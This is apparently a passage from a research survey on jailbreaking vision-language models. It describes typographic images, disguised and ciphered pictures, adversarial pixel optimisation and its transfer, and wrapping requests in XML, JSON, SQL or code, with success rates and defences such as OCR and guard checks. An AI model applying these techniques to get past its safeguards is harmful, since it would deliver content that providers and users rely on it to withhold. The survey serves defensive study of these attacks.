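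### Legibility as a condition of success

In the Cisco experiment, attacks succeeded least often with 6-pixel letters. The success rate rose steeply up to about 10 pixels, then changed little with larger letters. This may be because the architecture limits how much image detail a model retains. For example, shrinking a 1,024-pixel picture to LLaVA-1.5's 336 pixels would leave a 6-pixel letter about 2 pixels high, too small to keep its shape. The four models in the experiment probably retain more detail than that, but each has some limit.

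Distorting the picture had a similar effect. The researchers compared nine distortions with a new baseline, all using 20-pixel letters. Heavy blur cut the success rate from 18.0% to 0.7% for Claude, from 74.5% to 26.7% for Mistral and from 43.4% to 25.2% for Qwen3-VL. Turning the picture by 30 degrees cut all three rates by 40% to 55%, but GPT-4o's stayed at about 6%. Noise, a grey background and inverted colours changed little. The new baseline for Qwen3-VL was almost five points below the 48.2% from the earlier run at the same letter size, so differences of a few points are not meaningful here.

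Gong and colleagues tried noise as a defence. It reduced FigStep's success by no more than six points on three models, and it also made the models slightly less accurate on ordinary questions about images. A provider could stop more attacks by heavily blurring every image, but then the model could not read receipts or screenshots.

A low attack success rate may mean that the model could not read the image, not that it refused the request. To separate the two, *MMJailBench* (2026), which tested 16 models, also reports a success rate that excludes cases where the model misunderstood the input.

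### Text-image distance as a warning sign

Balakrishnan and colleagues looked for a cheap way to predict whether a model would read a picture as the intended text. They used embedding models that turn both text and images into vectors in a shared space, so that a picture of a dog lies near the word "dog". For a prompt *p* and its picture *I*, they scaled both vectors to length 1 and measured the distance between them:

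d(p, I) = ‖ v_image(I) − v_text(p) ‖

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and about 1.41 if they are at right angles. With one embedding model, JinaCLIP, the average distance fell from 1.265 for 6-pixel letters to 1.090 for 28-pixel letters. This corresponds to a rise in cosine similarity from 0.20 to 0.41, on a scale where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.

Attacks succeeded more often as the distance fell. Across the twelve letter sizes, the correlation between distance and success ranged from −0.71 to −0.93 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), depending on the embedding model and the target. A similar relationship held across the distortions for nearly every pairing of embedding model and target.

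These correlations probably mostly reflect legibility. Each compares averages for only twelve letter sizes and is strongly influenced by the smallest sizes, where both quantities change sharply. Between 12 and 28 pixels, the JinaCLIP distance kept falling, but the success rate also fell slightly for three of the four models. The distance also doesn't predict which kinds of jailbreak work on GPT-4o. Prompts from GPTFuzz, a tool that mutates known jailbreaks, had the smallest average distance, and none of them worked on GPT-4o as images. TAP prompts had a larger average distance and succeeded 38.4% of the time.

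In a Cisco blog post about the same study, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues suggest using the distance to pick out risky images for closer checks. But calculating it requires the intended text, which a defender does not have. They propose looking for images close to known attacks instead, although the experiments measured only the distance between each image and its own text. A clear photograph of a cake recipe would also be close to its text. A small distance means that a model will probably read the image, but a defender needs another way to determine whether the text is harmful.

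### Disguising the text in the picture

FigStep displays the forbidden words as readable text, so OCR can extract them and a safety-trained model may recognise them. Wang and colleagues attribute FigStep's weaker results on newer models to this. Their attack, Multi-Modal Linkage, disguises the request in the image, for example as mirrored writing, an encoded string or a sentence with harmless words in place of the important ones. The typed text explains how to recover the original. The attack also sets the task in a fictional story that encourages a harmful answer.

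Under the pancake ban, the picture might ask for an umbrella recipe while the typed message explains that "umbrella" means a flat breakfast cake. An OCR tool would transcribe the picture correctly, but the transcript would contain nothing forbidden. A guard that checked the transcript and the typed message separately would pass both, and only a guard that read them together could work out the request. Mirrored writing defeats the check at the transcription step, because ordinary OCR software is likely to return gibberish.

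The attack often worked on the models of 2024. On FigStep's 500 questions, the four disguises succeeded against GPT-4o between 96.0% and 97.8% of the time, compared with 33.0% for FigStep's own attack. They succeeded less often against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 22.4% to 69.4%. Claude was most resistant to encoded text, which the researchers suspect Anthropic had trained it to recognise.

The fictional story contributed more to these rates than the disguise did. In tests on GPT-4o, the disguise alone raised the success rate from 34.0% to 75.2%, while the story alone, with the request in plain view, raised it to 89.8%. A version that OCR would transcribe easily could therefore keep most of the attack's effect on the model. The experiment did not include an input guard, so it did not measure whether the disguise helps the attack get past one. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen,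 Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) retested two of the disguises on five models and found sharp differences between them.

### Flowcharts

Zhang and colleagues kept the words readable but arranged them as a flowchart. A language model first turned a harmful request into short steps outlining the answer, and software drew the steps as connected boxes. A harmless typed prompt then asked the target model to fill in the details.

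They tested seven models from 2024 on 50 requests, using three layouts and counting a request as answered if any layout worked. Gemini 1.5, LLaVA-Next, Qwen2-VL and InternVL-2.5 each answered 90% or more; GPT-4o answered 30%, GPT-4o mini 10% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4%. When they typed the same request and steps as text, Gemini 1.5 answered 36%, LLaVA-Next 16% and InternVL-2.5 6%. The other four models answered none.

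The comparison is unfair because it allows three attempts with images but only one with text. With only the vertical layout, Gemini 1.5 still answered 76% of requests, so the image clearly mattered for that model, while Claude answered none. Chen and colleagues left flowcharts out of their retest because the method needs a specially trained generator, and it is unclear whether current models resist it better.

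Setting the flowchart text in ornate fonts that people find hard to read had mixed results. The most effective font raised the success rate against Claude from 4% to 28%, or from 2 to 14 of 50 requests, but no font raised the rate against GPT-4o. Unusual lettering may make harm harder for a model to recognise even when the model can still read the text, though with 50 requests and five fonts, some of the rise could be chance.

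Llama Guard 3 Vision, a guard model from Meta that accepts images, only reduced the attack's average success rate from 58.6% to 51.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such guards are better at recognising harmful pictures than at understanding harmful text inside images. A provider can't assume that a guard model that accepts images also covers requests written inside them.

### What OCR and a text check would catch

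Gong and colleagues ran OCR on their own pictures, which detected the text in 89% of them. They then used two text classifiers to check whether the extracted words were harmful. Llama-2-Chat flagged 40% and OpenAI's moderation service flagged 30%. OCR followed by a classifier would therefore have caught roughly 36% of the pictures with Llama-2-Chat (0.89 × 0.40) and 27% with OpenAI's service.

Reading the text in the images was clearly easier than recognising it as harmful. The low rates reflect the test as much as the classifiers, because three of the ten topics are legal, financial and health advice, and requests for these don't look harmful when written down. The classifiers were also general-purpose tools from 2023 and 2024, and a modern guard model would probably flag more. But a guard model that checks a transcript of an image can't find more harm in it than it would if the same words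 were typed.

None of these studies ran OCR and a current guard model against every form of the attack, so the table below gives predictions based on how each form works.

| What the picture contains | What OCR would extract | Whether a text check could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A plain request in clear letters | The request | Yes, if it would catch the same words typed |
| Faint or ornate letters | Part of the request, or nothing | Only if OCR reads them as well as the model does |
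| A request divided among several pictures | Harmless fragments | Only if the system joins the fragments first |
| Harmless words standing in for forbidden ones | The harmless words | Only if the guard also gets the typed explanation and can apply it |
| Mirrored or encoded writing | Gibberish or a code | Only if the system undoes the disguise first |
| A flowchart of readable steps | The words, possibly out of order | Often, if the steps look harmful on their own |

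The second row is the hardest to fix with better checking, because the OCR software and the protected model can extract different text from the same image. To evade OCR, Gong and colleagues made a version of FigStep with text that almost matched its background. It still succeeded on 52% to 68% of questions with three open models. One remedy is to have the protected model transcribe the image, so that the guard checks the text the model reads.

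An output guard checks the model's reply, so it doesn't need to read the picture. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that output checks can detect Multi-Modal Linkage because the attack leaves the harmful answer in ordinary language. In their set-up, the model also writes out the recovered request before answering, so the words that OCR missed in the picture appear as plain text in the reply.

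## Images that carry a request without spelling it out

OCR doesn't help when a picture contains no harmful sentence. Some of these pictures show or hint at something forbidden, and the model has to infer the meaning. Others look like ordinary photographs or coloured noise, but an attacker has adjusted their pixels to make the model less likely to refuse a request typed beside them.

### Meaning supplied by a picture

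Under the pancake ban, a user could upload a photograph of a pancake and type "How do I make this?" The typed text doesn't mention pancakes and the photograph contains no words, so a guard has to identify the food and connect it with the question to tell what the user wants.

The best-known early test of this kind of attack is *MM-SafetyBench* (2023), a benchmark of 1,680 harmful requests in 13 categories, presented at the ECCV conference in 2024. The researchers first paired harmful questions with either a matching image or a random one, and attacks succeeded clearly more often with the matching image. They suggested that a matching image activates the connection between vision and language, which developers usually train without safety examples, while an unrelated image leaves the language model to refuse as usual.

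That explanation doesn't hold for newer models in general. In Li and colleagues' tests, most models refused typed requests about as often with a harmful picture attached as without one.

Many of the benchmark's pictures are also hard to interpret. In *Dressed in Authority*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) redrew them with a stronger image generator and asked GPT-4.1 whether each conveyed its intended meaning. The model judged 70.2% ambiguous. One picture meant to show someone hacking into a database could be taken to show someone archiving documents. A model that gives a harmless answer to such a picture may just have misunderstood it. Newer benchmarks try to track this. In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) label how well the image and the text each hide the harm.

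HADES, another attack from 2024, also relies on generated images with harmful content. Liu and colleagues tried it on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, using a small version of MM-SafetyBench. The attack got no answers to requests about illegal activity, hate speech or malware. GPT-4.1 answered every request in four other categories, including legal, financial and health advice, but it also answered those when they were typed without an image.

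On the same test, VisCo, a 2025 attack that builds up context over several turns, got answers to 55.3% of the illegal-activity requests and 88.0% of the malware requests. The malware category seems to contain only five requests, so the 88.0% figure is rough.

An image can also change how a model treats a request it understands. Liu and colleagues put a photograph and a toned-down version of the request on a page that looked like a journal article, a newspaper or an official form. OCR would extract the toned-down wording, which a text guard might or might not flag. On 500 requests, the attack succeeded 61.2% of the time against GPT-5.1, 63.6% against Gemini 3 and 60.2% against Grok 4.1. The original photographs and questions succeeded 5.4%, 7.8% and 18.6% of the time.

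The researchers think models have learned to trust official-looking documents. But part of the effect came from rewording the request, which raised the average success rate on GPT-4o from 9.2% to 35.2%. Adding the page together with a new typed instruction raised it to 66.3%. A test that removed only the logos gives better evidence that layout matters. The success rate fell from 74.0% to 53.7% with a journal page and from 41.6% to 26.6% with a newspaper page.

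### Four visual attacks and their text versions

Azulay and colleagues ran the most useful experiment on inferred meaning, because they paired each visual attack with a text-only version. If the text version works equally well, the attack succeeds because of the disguise rather than the image.

They started from 159 requests in HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and moved the telltale content out of the typed message in four ways. With pancakes standing in for the forbidden subject, the attacks look like this:

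- **Visual cipher.** One picture shows the whole request as a row of symbols, and another gives a key that matches symbols to words. OCR would find the request's words in the key, but out of order and among unrelated ones.
- **Object replacement.** A kitchen scene contains batter, syrup and a hot pan, but a banana lies where the pancake should be. The model has to infer what belongs there.
- **Text replacement.** A cookbook cover keeps its design and picture, but a harmless word has taken the place of "pancake" in the title.
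- **Analogy riddle.** A set of harmless pictures forms an analogy whose answer is "pancake".

The text versions used nonsense words and a typed key instead of symbols, and the riddles were written in words. Both kinds of replacement were matched with a set of sentences in which a harmless word replaced the harmful one.

Three models graded each reply as a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance. The majority grade was used, with ties going to the lowest grade, and only full compliance counted as a success. All three judges agreed on 84.3% of 3,975 evaluations, and the dispute was between refusal and full compliance in only 24 cases. Two of the judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also among the models under attack. An appendix gives a looser definition of success for text replacement that includes partial compliance, so those results may not be strictly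 comparable with the rest.

In the table, a request counts as answered if any of five attempts succeeded. For riddles, it counts if any combination of the prepared riddles worked.

| Requests answered | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher, text | 10.7% | 89.3% | 15.1% | 5.7% | 84.9% | 86.8% |
| Cipher, image | 40.9% | 97.5% | 14.5% | 8.2% | 87.4% | 86.2% |
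| Replacement, text | 8.1% | 58.8% | 19.0% | 16.9% | 39.0% | 29.5% |
| Object replacement, image | 4.1% | 52.0% | 45.6% | 11.5% | 41.1% | 35.6% |
| Text replacement, image | 12.9% | 32.8% | 48.6% | 14.4% | 58.1% | 51.5% |
| Riddle, text | 39.6% | 67.9% | not reported | 24.5% | 62.3% | 51.6% |
| Riddle, image | 13.8% | 52.2% | 6.3% | 13.2% | 38.4% | 29.6% |

The image versions did better in 11 of the 23 comparisons. If refusals learned on text regularly failed to apply to images, they should have done better in nearly all of them. Azulay and colleagues describe a systematic gap between safety on text and safety on images, but in their own controls the gap depends on the model and the attack.

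The cipher results for Claude Haiku 4.5 are the best evidence that the image itself can matter. Claude answered 65 requests when the cipher was in a picture and 17 when it was typed. Over all attempts, it refused 95.2% of the typed ciphers but only 45.8% of those in pictures, and it misunderstood another 37.2% of the pictures. The gap varied by topic. Claude answered 24 of 33 cybercrime requests as pictures and 2 as text, but it answered 9 of 27 misinformation requests in either format.

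The typed and picture versions aren't perfectly matched, because a message full of nonsense words looks odd in a way that a row of coloured shapes doesn't. Wang and colleagues had already suspected that Anthropic trained Claude to recognise encoded text. If so, that training may have helped Claude catch the typed cipher but not the picture version.

On the other models, the disguise accounted for most of the effect. Gemini 3 Flash answered 89.3% of the typed ciphers, so putting them in a picture could add little. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the difference between the typed and picture versions was one request out of 159.

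A model can respond differently to typed and pictured requests even when the success rates are equal. Qwen3-VL-32B answered about the same share of ciphers whether they were typed or shown as pictures, but it refused 33.0% of the typed attempts and 20.3% of the pictures. It misunderstood 2.0% of the typed attempts and 12.8% of the pictures. Pictures made the model less likely to refuse but more likely to misunderstand, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

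In the replacement attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 19.0% of requests when the clues were in sentences and nearly half when they were in pictures, while Gemini 3 Flash was most vulnerable to the sentences. Both Qwen models were more vulnerable to altered text in pictures than to altered sentences, perhaps because the design of a familiar poster or book cover helps a model work out the missing word.

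Riddles worked better as jailbreaks in words than in pictures for all five models tested with both, mainly because the models solved fewer of the picture riddles. Claude misunderstood 25.0% of the word riddles and 60.0% of the picture riddles. Its full compliance, averaged across the judges, fell from 40.4% with words to 13.9% with pictures.

Azulay and colleagues also ran older attacks on the same requests, and some still worked well. FigStep, which writes the request openly in the image, got answers to 45.9% of requests from Claude Haiku 4.5, more than any of the four new attacks, so an attacker doesn't necessarily need to disguise the request, at least against some models. MM-SafetyBench, which combines a generated picture with written text, reached 60.8% on Qwen3-VL-32B but only 6.1% on GPT-5.2. HADES averaged 13.2% across the six models.

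GPT-5.2 resisted nearly everything. Of the 13 requests it answered under the visual cipher, 11 were for misinformation and none concerned chemical or biological weapons.

The main comparison shows how much an image adds to a disguised request. It doesn't include the original requests typed plainly, so it can't show the effect of the disguise itself. The results also come from a single collection of requests, and the replacement and riddle attacks depend on how well an image generator drew the clues.

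### Why a replaced object can still convey its meaning

The same researchers looked inside Qwen3-VL to see how a model could infer a harmful object that the picture no longer showed. Swapping the object nearly removed the refusal signal in one model. In a smaller model, words for the original object stayed prominent in the later layers.

To map where in the picture these words appeared, they then took the model's internal vector at each image patch and calculated which vocabulary words it pointed towards. In the early and middle layers, the harmless word was strongest on the replacement object. In later layers, words for the dangerous object were often strongest on the things around the replacement. In the kitchen scene, "banana" would be strongest on the banana, and "pancake" on the syrup and the pan.

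One explanation is that refusal depends mostly on the visible object, while interpreting the request draws on the whole scene. Azulay and colleagues suggest that the model may check for harm before it has combined the parts of the scene. The evidence for this is thin. The layer-by-layer results are averages over 20 original pictures and their edited versions, and the refusal measurements come from a different model. The method also measures which word a model is likely to write next, which isn't quite the same as how it interprets the picture.

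### Pixels adjusted by optimisation

A picture doesn't have to mean anything to weaken a refusal. An attacker who has a copy of a model can calculate how each pixel affects its reply, then change the pixels to make a chosen reply more likely. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. In its usual form, the attacker looks for

x* = argmin over x′ of Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | x′, qᵢ), with |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every j

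x is the original image and x′ is an altered version of it. Each qᵢ is a typed request, yᵢ is the reply the attacker wants, and p is the probability that the model gives that reply. The index j runs over the colour values of all the pixels, ε is the most that any one of them may change, and x* is the best altered image found. The term −log p is 4.6 when p is 0.01 and 0.7 when p is 0.5, so a smaller sum means the model is more likely to give the replies the attacker wants. A small ε keeps the picture looking like the original, but an attacker who doesn't care how it looks can drop the limit.

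Pixels suit this search because they can change by tiny amounts. The gradient, which the attacker computes from the model's weights, shows whether brightening a given pixel slightly would raise or lower the sum. The attacker nudges every pixel in the helpful direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats, and each step yields a valid image. A text attack has to swap whole tokens and check whether each swap helps, because no word lies a hundredth of the way from "cake" to "bread".

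Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, compared searching for an adversarial image with searching for adversarial text on MiniGPT-4. The text search took about 12 times as much computation and lowered the loss less, even when the image search was limited to small changes to the original picture. The image search also has far more options to try, since a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 10^362,507 possible versions, while 32 words from a 10,000-word vocabulary can form 10^128 sequences. The researchers caution that better text methods might narrow the gap.

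Qi and colleagues optimised an image to make a model produce 66 derogatory sentences, with no requests attached. They then gave MiniGPT-4 the image with 40 harmful typed instructions and checked ten replies to each by hand. With an ordinary picture, the model complied 48.9% of the time on disinformation and 50.1% on violence and crime. When the image was optimised without a limit on how much it could be altered, those rates rose to 91.1% and 84.0%. The target sentences weren't about either subject, so the image had weakened refusals in general as well as teaching the model to repeat those sentences.

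Optimising the pixels makes the model less likely to refuse, but it doesn't hide the request. In this experiment, the harmful instruction was typed in plain words next to the picture, where a text filter could scan it. The attack would get past such a filter only if the instruction were also disguised.

When the researchers added noise to the perturbed images and then cleaned them up with an image generator, the share of toxic replies in a separate test usually fell to about the level without an attack. They warn that an attacker who expects this defence might design an image to survive it.

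MiniGPT-4 and the other two models in the study date from 2023 and had much weaker protections than current models. An attacker also can't compute gradients for a closed commercial model, so an attack would need an image made on another model to work on the closed one too.

### Whether optimised images transfer

Early evidence gave attackers some reason to think that an image made on one model would work on others. Qi and colleagues made images on one of three models and tried them on the other two. An image from MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic replies from 34.2% to 57.5% in InstructBLIP, which uses the same language model, and from 9.2% to 17.9% in LLaVA, which uses a different one. These results are for the most effective of several images tried on each pair of models. Toxic replies are also easier to elicit than useful answers to harmful requests.

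Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between models, using more than 40 open models. They optimised images against single models and groups of eight, and used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and helpful the replies were. The images always worked on the models they were made for, but had little or no effect on any other, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. Safety training made no visible difference to how long the attacked models took to jailbreak.

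The researchers then tried easier cases, using models that had started from identical weights and received overlapping image training. An image made on one of these models raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original model. When they kept training one model on the same data, the image gradually lost its effect. An image transferred well when they optimised it against eight models closely related to the target, but an attacker seldom has eight near-copies of a commercial model.

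The images may have failed to transfer for two reasons. First, an image has so many adjustable values that the search can exploit quirks of a single model. Breaking eight models at once took no longer than breaking one, which supports this explanation. Second, the network that connects the vision encoder to the language model may matter. Changing only how this network and the language model were trained together stopped transfer, even between models that started out identical. Schaeffer and colleagues noted that transferable images may still exist, although they failed to find any.

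Their models are now old, but attempts on newer commercial models have also mostly failed. When Liu and colleagues used the 2023 method against closed models, it succeeded on 1.2% of requests for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.0% for Qwen-VL-Max. The images transferred poorly to these models, but an image optimised on a model's own weights might still work.

### UltraBreak

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, claim that images made on a single surrogate model transfer much better to other models with their method, UltraBreak. It limits how far the search can exploit the surrogate's quirks by requiring the image to be fairly smooth and to keep working when it is shifted, rotated or resized. It also rewards replies that are close in meaning to the target, rather than requiring exact words.

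The researchers made one image using Qwen2-VL-7B and used it for every request and every other model. UltraBreak also rewords the typed request to encourage compliance, so comparing its results with those for the plain request means attributing some of the wording's effect to the image. The researchers also ran the reworded request without the image on most of the models, so the two effects can be separated there. The results below are for AdvBench, a collection of plainly harmful requests.

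| Requests answered | Plain request | Reworded, no image | Reworded, with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 4.4% | not reported | 30.4% |

The image clearly transferred to Qwen2.5-VL and GLM, which almost never answered without it. On LLaVA-1.6, the wording accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. The 52.2% average for the five models is therefore a fair measure of the whole attack, but it overstates the image's contribution.

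On the other two collections, UltraBreak averaged 71.1% and 58.5% across the same five models, compared with 40.6% and 35.1% for plain requests. FigStep averaged 66.5% on the first of these collections without any optimisation, but it needs a new picture for every request.

Success rates are also a poor measure of how useful the answers were. A separate grader scored the AdvBench replies from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing they were. The average was 0.79 for LLaVA-1.6, but 0.27 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.19 for GLM.

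The evidence on commercial models is weaker. UltraBreak raised the success rate from 26.0% to 38.8% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28.0% to 42.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6.0% to 16.0% on Claude 3 Haiku. Cui and colleagues left the most harmful requests out of this test, partly so that the providers wouldn't ban them. The percentages suggest that about 50 requests remained, which would mean that Claude's answers rose from 3 to 8. The test covered only small, cheap models, and Claude 3 Haiku dates from 2024. It also didn't separate the effect of the image from the effect of the wording on these models.

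Model size may affect how well the attack transfers. In tests on Qwen2.5-VL models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, it generally transferred better to the smaller ones. It also improved when the surrogate was larger, so the researchers expect that a bigger surrogate could threaten bigger targets, but they haven't tested surrogates larger than 7 billion parameters.

These results are compatible with the earlier failures. Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested that transfer might require tighter constraints on the image, and UltraBreak adds such constraints. Without them, its image still worked on most requests to the surrogate but did much worse on most of the other models. The constraints also made shapes resembling letters appear in the image. Cui and colleagues suspect that these shapes transfer because so many models learn to read text in pictures.

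### Access, cost and visibility

The two kinds of attack suit different attackers and leave different traces.

| | Meaning left to inference | Optimised pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Sending images and reading the replies | The target's weights, or a surrogate whose images transfer to it |
| Main cost | New pictures for each request, and often several attempts | Computation at the start, after which one image serves many requests |
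| What a reviewer sees in the image | A puzzle, or a scene or title with something out of place | Faint noise on a photograph, or obvious noise and letter-like shapes |
| What the typed text contains | Placeholders or a reference to the picture | The request itself, in the experiments described here |

Making pictures for inference attacks can be laborious. For text replacement alone, Azulay and colleagues needed images for 308 terms and aimed for up to three of each. A cipher takes much less work, because ordinary software can draw the symbols. Neither attack requires knowledge of how the target works, so a user of a normal chat window could try them.

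When an image uses a replaced object or a riddle, a human reviewer has an advantage over OCR because a person can also work out what is missing. But the reviewer needs to see the image together with the typed message. A photograph of a banana in a frying pan just looks strange without the question that came with it.

A reviewer may not notice the change in an optimised image if it is small enough, and knowing that a photograph contains noise doesn't tell them what the noise does to a model. UltraBreak's images have the best evidence of transfer, and they are easier to notice because their pattern isn't hidden in a photograph. If the harmful request is in the typed text, the reviewer may not need the image to spot it.

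## Requests wrapped in XML, JSON and other markup

Markup hides less from a text filter than an image does, but it can still help a jailbreak in three ways. Most published attacks combine at least two of them.

### What markup does to a request

Markup can make a request look unusual. Suppose a provider has trained its assistant to refuse questions about pancakes, and a user sends an XML record with "recipe" in the document type tag and "pancake" in the subject tag. The record contains the words that identify the request, but they don't form a sentence. Because of mismatched generalisation, the assistant may not refuse.

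Markup can also present a question as a routine task, such as filling in a form. For example, a user might send a JSON recipe card with the dish named and the method blank, and ask the model to complete it. Or the user might ask what a short program about breakfast would print. Neither message asks for a recipe outright, but completing the card produces one. The pressure to comply comes from competing objectives, as with FigStep's unfinished writing. The model can still refuse, because the form is only part of the prompt, not a schema that software enforces during generation.

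The last effect is to make a user's text look as if it came from the operator, meaning the company or developer running the assistant. A user could paste in text formatted like a settings file, with a line that permits breakfast topics, and then ask about pancakes in plain words. The file doesn't change any real settings, but the model was trained on many configuration files that usually do set rules, so it may treat this one as if it did too.

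These effects need different remedies. Adding XML examples to safety training should help with the unfamiliar format, but even a model that handles XML perfectly could treat a user's settings file as the operator's.

### Twelve structures with no further disguise

*StructuralSleight* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2024) was an early broad test of harmful requests placed in unusual structures. It put 520 requests from AdvBench into each of 12 structures and sent every version to six models, for a total of 37,440 queries. The harmful phrase stayed readable. Every structure also came with an instruction to fill in its blanks, so the results don't separate the effect of the unusual format from that of the form-filling task. Five of the 12 structures are shown here.

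| Attack success rate | XML | JSON | HTML table | Graph | Python class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.4% | 59.6% | 49.8% | 90.4% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 4.6% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 5.4% | 3.3% | 37.7% | 23.1% |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.4% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 13.9% | 17.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.0% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 5.2% | 29.4% |
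| Published average | 3.2% | 11.2% | 9.0% | 24.9% | 29.8% |

The published averages differ from the means of these columns by up to 1.4 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest OpenAI model in the test, accounts for most of the XML and JSON averages. Without it, JSON averages 1.8% and XML 0.3%. Plain-text requests from a subset of the same collection never succeeded on any of the six models, so on the other five, wrapping requests in XML or JSON worked barely better than not disguising them.

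The attacks succeeded much more often only when the researchers disguised the request a second time. For each model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, they took the best structure from each of four families, then scrambled the harmful phrase, encoded it, or hid the task among harmless ones. The best combination for each model succeeded 95.6% of the time against Claude 2.0, 94.6% against GPT-4o, 92.3% against Llama 3, 82.3% against Claude 3 Opus and 60.2% against GPT-4. An attacker had to match the disguise to the model. The encoding used in the best attack on GPT-4o succeeded only 1.5% of the time on Claude 3 Opus when combined with a structure from the same family.

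XML and JSON seem to have been eliminated before this stage. Only the best performer from each family was kept, and the Python class, which was in the same family, outperformed them on every model. The rates above 90% are therefore not evidence about XML or JSON.

Combining both kinds of extra disguise lowered the best rate for all five models. It fell slightly for GPT-4o, to 91.0%, and sharply for Claude 2.0, to 17.9%. Li, Xing and colleagues think the prompts became too complicated for the models to follow.

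All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates don't describe current models. Even against these older models, wrapping a request in XML or JSON was a weak attack by itself.

### Data formats and query languages

*StructTransform* (Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues, 2025) changed the requests more thoroughly, using a language model to rewrite 159 requests from HarmBench in various formal languages. A JSON version described data for the target model to supply, with the parts of the request spread over nested fields. A version in SQL, the common language for querying databases, requested records from a database that didn't exist, so the target had to invent them. A request for a pancake recipe, for example, would become a query for the contents of an imaginary recipe table.

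The researchers tried each request up to ten times, with a new rewrite each time, and counted it as answered if any attempt worked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, answered 0.6% of the requests when they were typed plainly. It responded to the rewritten ones as follows.

| Format | Requests answered | Attempts refused | Answered with encoding and role-play added |
|---|---|---|---|
| XML | 14.5% | 80.8% | 67.3% |
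| JSON | 17.0% | 81.0% | 93.7% |
| SQL | 88.7% | 7.9% | 96.9% |
| Cypher, a language for graph databases | 82.4% | 20.0% | 96.9% |
| Sylph, invented for the study | 9.4% | 83.8% | 48.4% |
| Symlogix, invented for the study | 23.3% | 72.0% | 61.6% |

GPT-4o was more vulnerable, answering 62.3% of the requests in JSON and 96.2% in SQL. The JSON figure is much higher than the 5.4% in StructuralSleight, which tried each request only once and left the harmful phrase in one piece. The two studies also used different requests and judges. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences.

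Yoosuf and colleagues suggest that JSON attacks succeeded less often than SQL attacks on the stronger models because JSON attacks already appeared in collections of adversarial prompts, so safety training was more likely to cover them. This is a reasonable explanation for the gap between JSON and SQL, but it doesn't fit the results for the invented languages well. Claude refused most attempts in Sylph and Symlogix, which no earlier safety training could have included, so novelty alone was evidently not enough to get past it. SQL may have worked better because a query is a request for results and a data format isn't. That can't be the whole explanation either, since the invented languages came with sample queries and answers.

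Llama 3.2-90B, also from 2024, was far easier to attack this way and answered more than 70% of the requests in each invented language.

Adding an encoding and a role-play to JSON requests raised the success rate on Claude from 17.0% to 93.7%. The researchers didn't test the same encoding and role-play on Claude without a format, so it is unclear how much JSON contributed. They did run that test on Llama 3.2-90B, where the success rate was 36% with the encoding and role-play alone, 78.6% with JSON alone, and 94.3% with all three. A single attempt with the full combination still succeeded on Claude roughly 80% of the time, so the use of ten attempts wasn't the main reason for its high rate.

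OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, was more resistant. The combined attack in Cypher got answers to 46.5% of the requests, and trying other formats on the remaining requests raised the total to 77.9%.

### Requests posed as programs

The form-filling effect is clearest in an attack that uses code. *BreakFun* (Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas, 2025) asked models what a piece of code would print. To answer, the model has to imagine an object with named fields and make up their contents. If the request were for a pancake recipe, the object would be a breakfast dish, and its contents would amount to the recipe. The code itself would be harmless if run.

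The researchers tested 13 models with requests from JailbreakBench. Three people classified every response, counting an attack as successful only if the answer gave specific, usable detail. The attack succeeded 89% of the time on average, with rates of about 98% on open models the researchers ran themselves and 78% on models accessed through an API. Several of the models date from 2025, including gpt-oss-20B (96%), GPT-4.1 Mini (86%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (77%). The lowest success rate was 25%, against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

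They then removed parts of the attack on three open models, where the full version averaged 94%.

| Version of the attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 94% |
| Without the innocent introduction | 86% |
| Without the request for step-by-step reasoning | 72% |
| With neutral field names | 66% |
| Without the class definition that sets out the fields | 35% |

The drop to 35% shows that much of the attack's success depended on the structure. The field names mattered too. With neutral names, the models often did the exercise but filled the fields with harmless content. So the programming task seems to get the model to comply, while the names steer it towards the forbidden answer. A guard can read those names. In a separate test, Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas found that safety judges caught more of these prompts when a model first wrote out the ordinary language in them, which is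 a simple way to normalise structured input.

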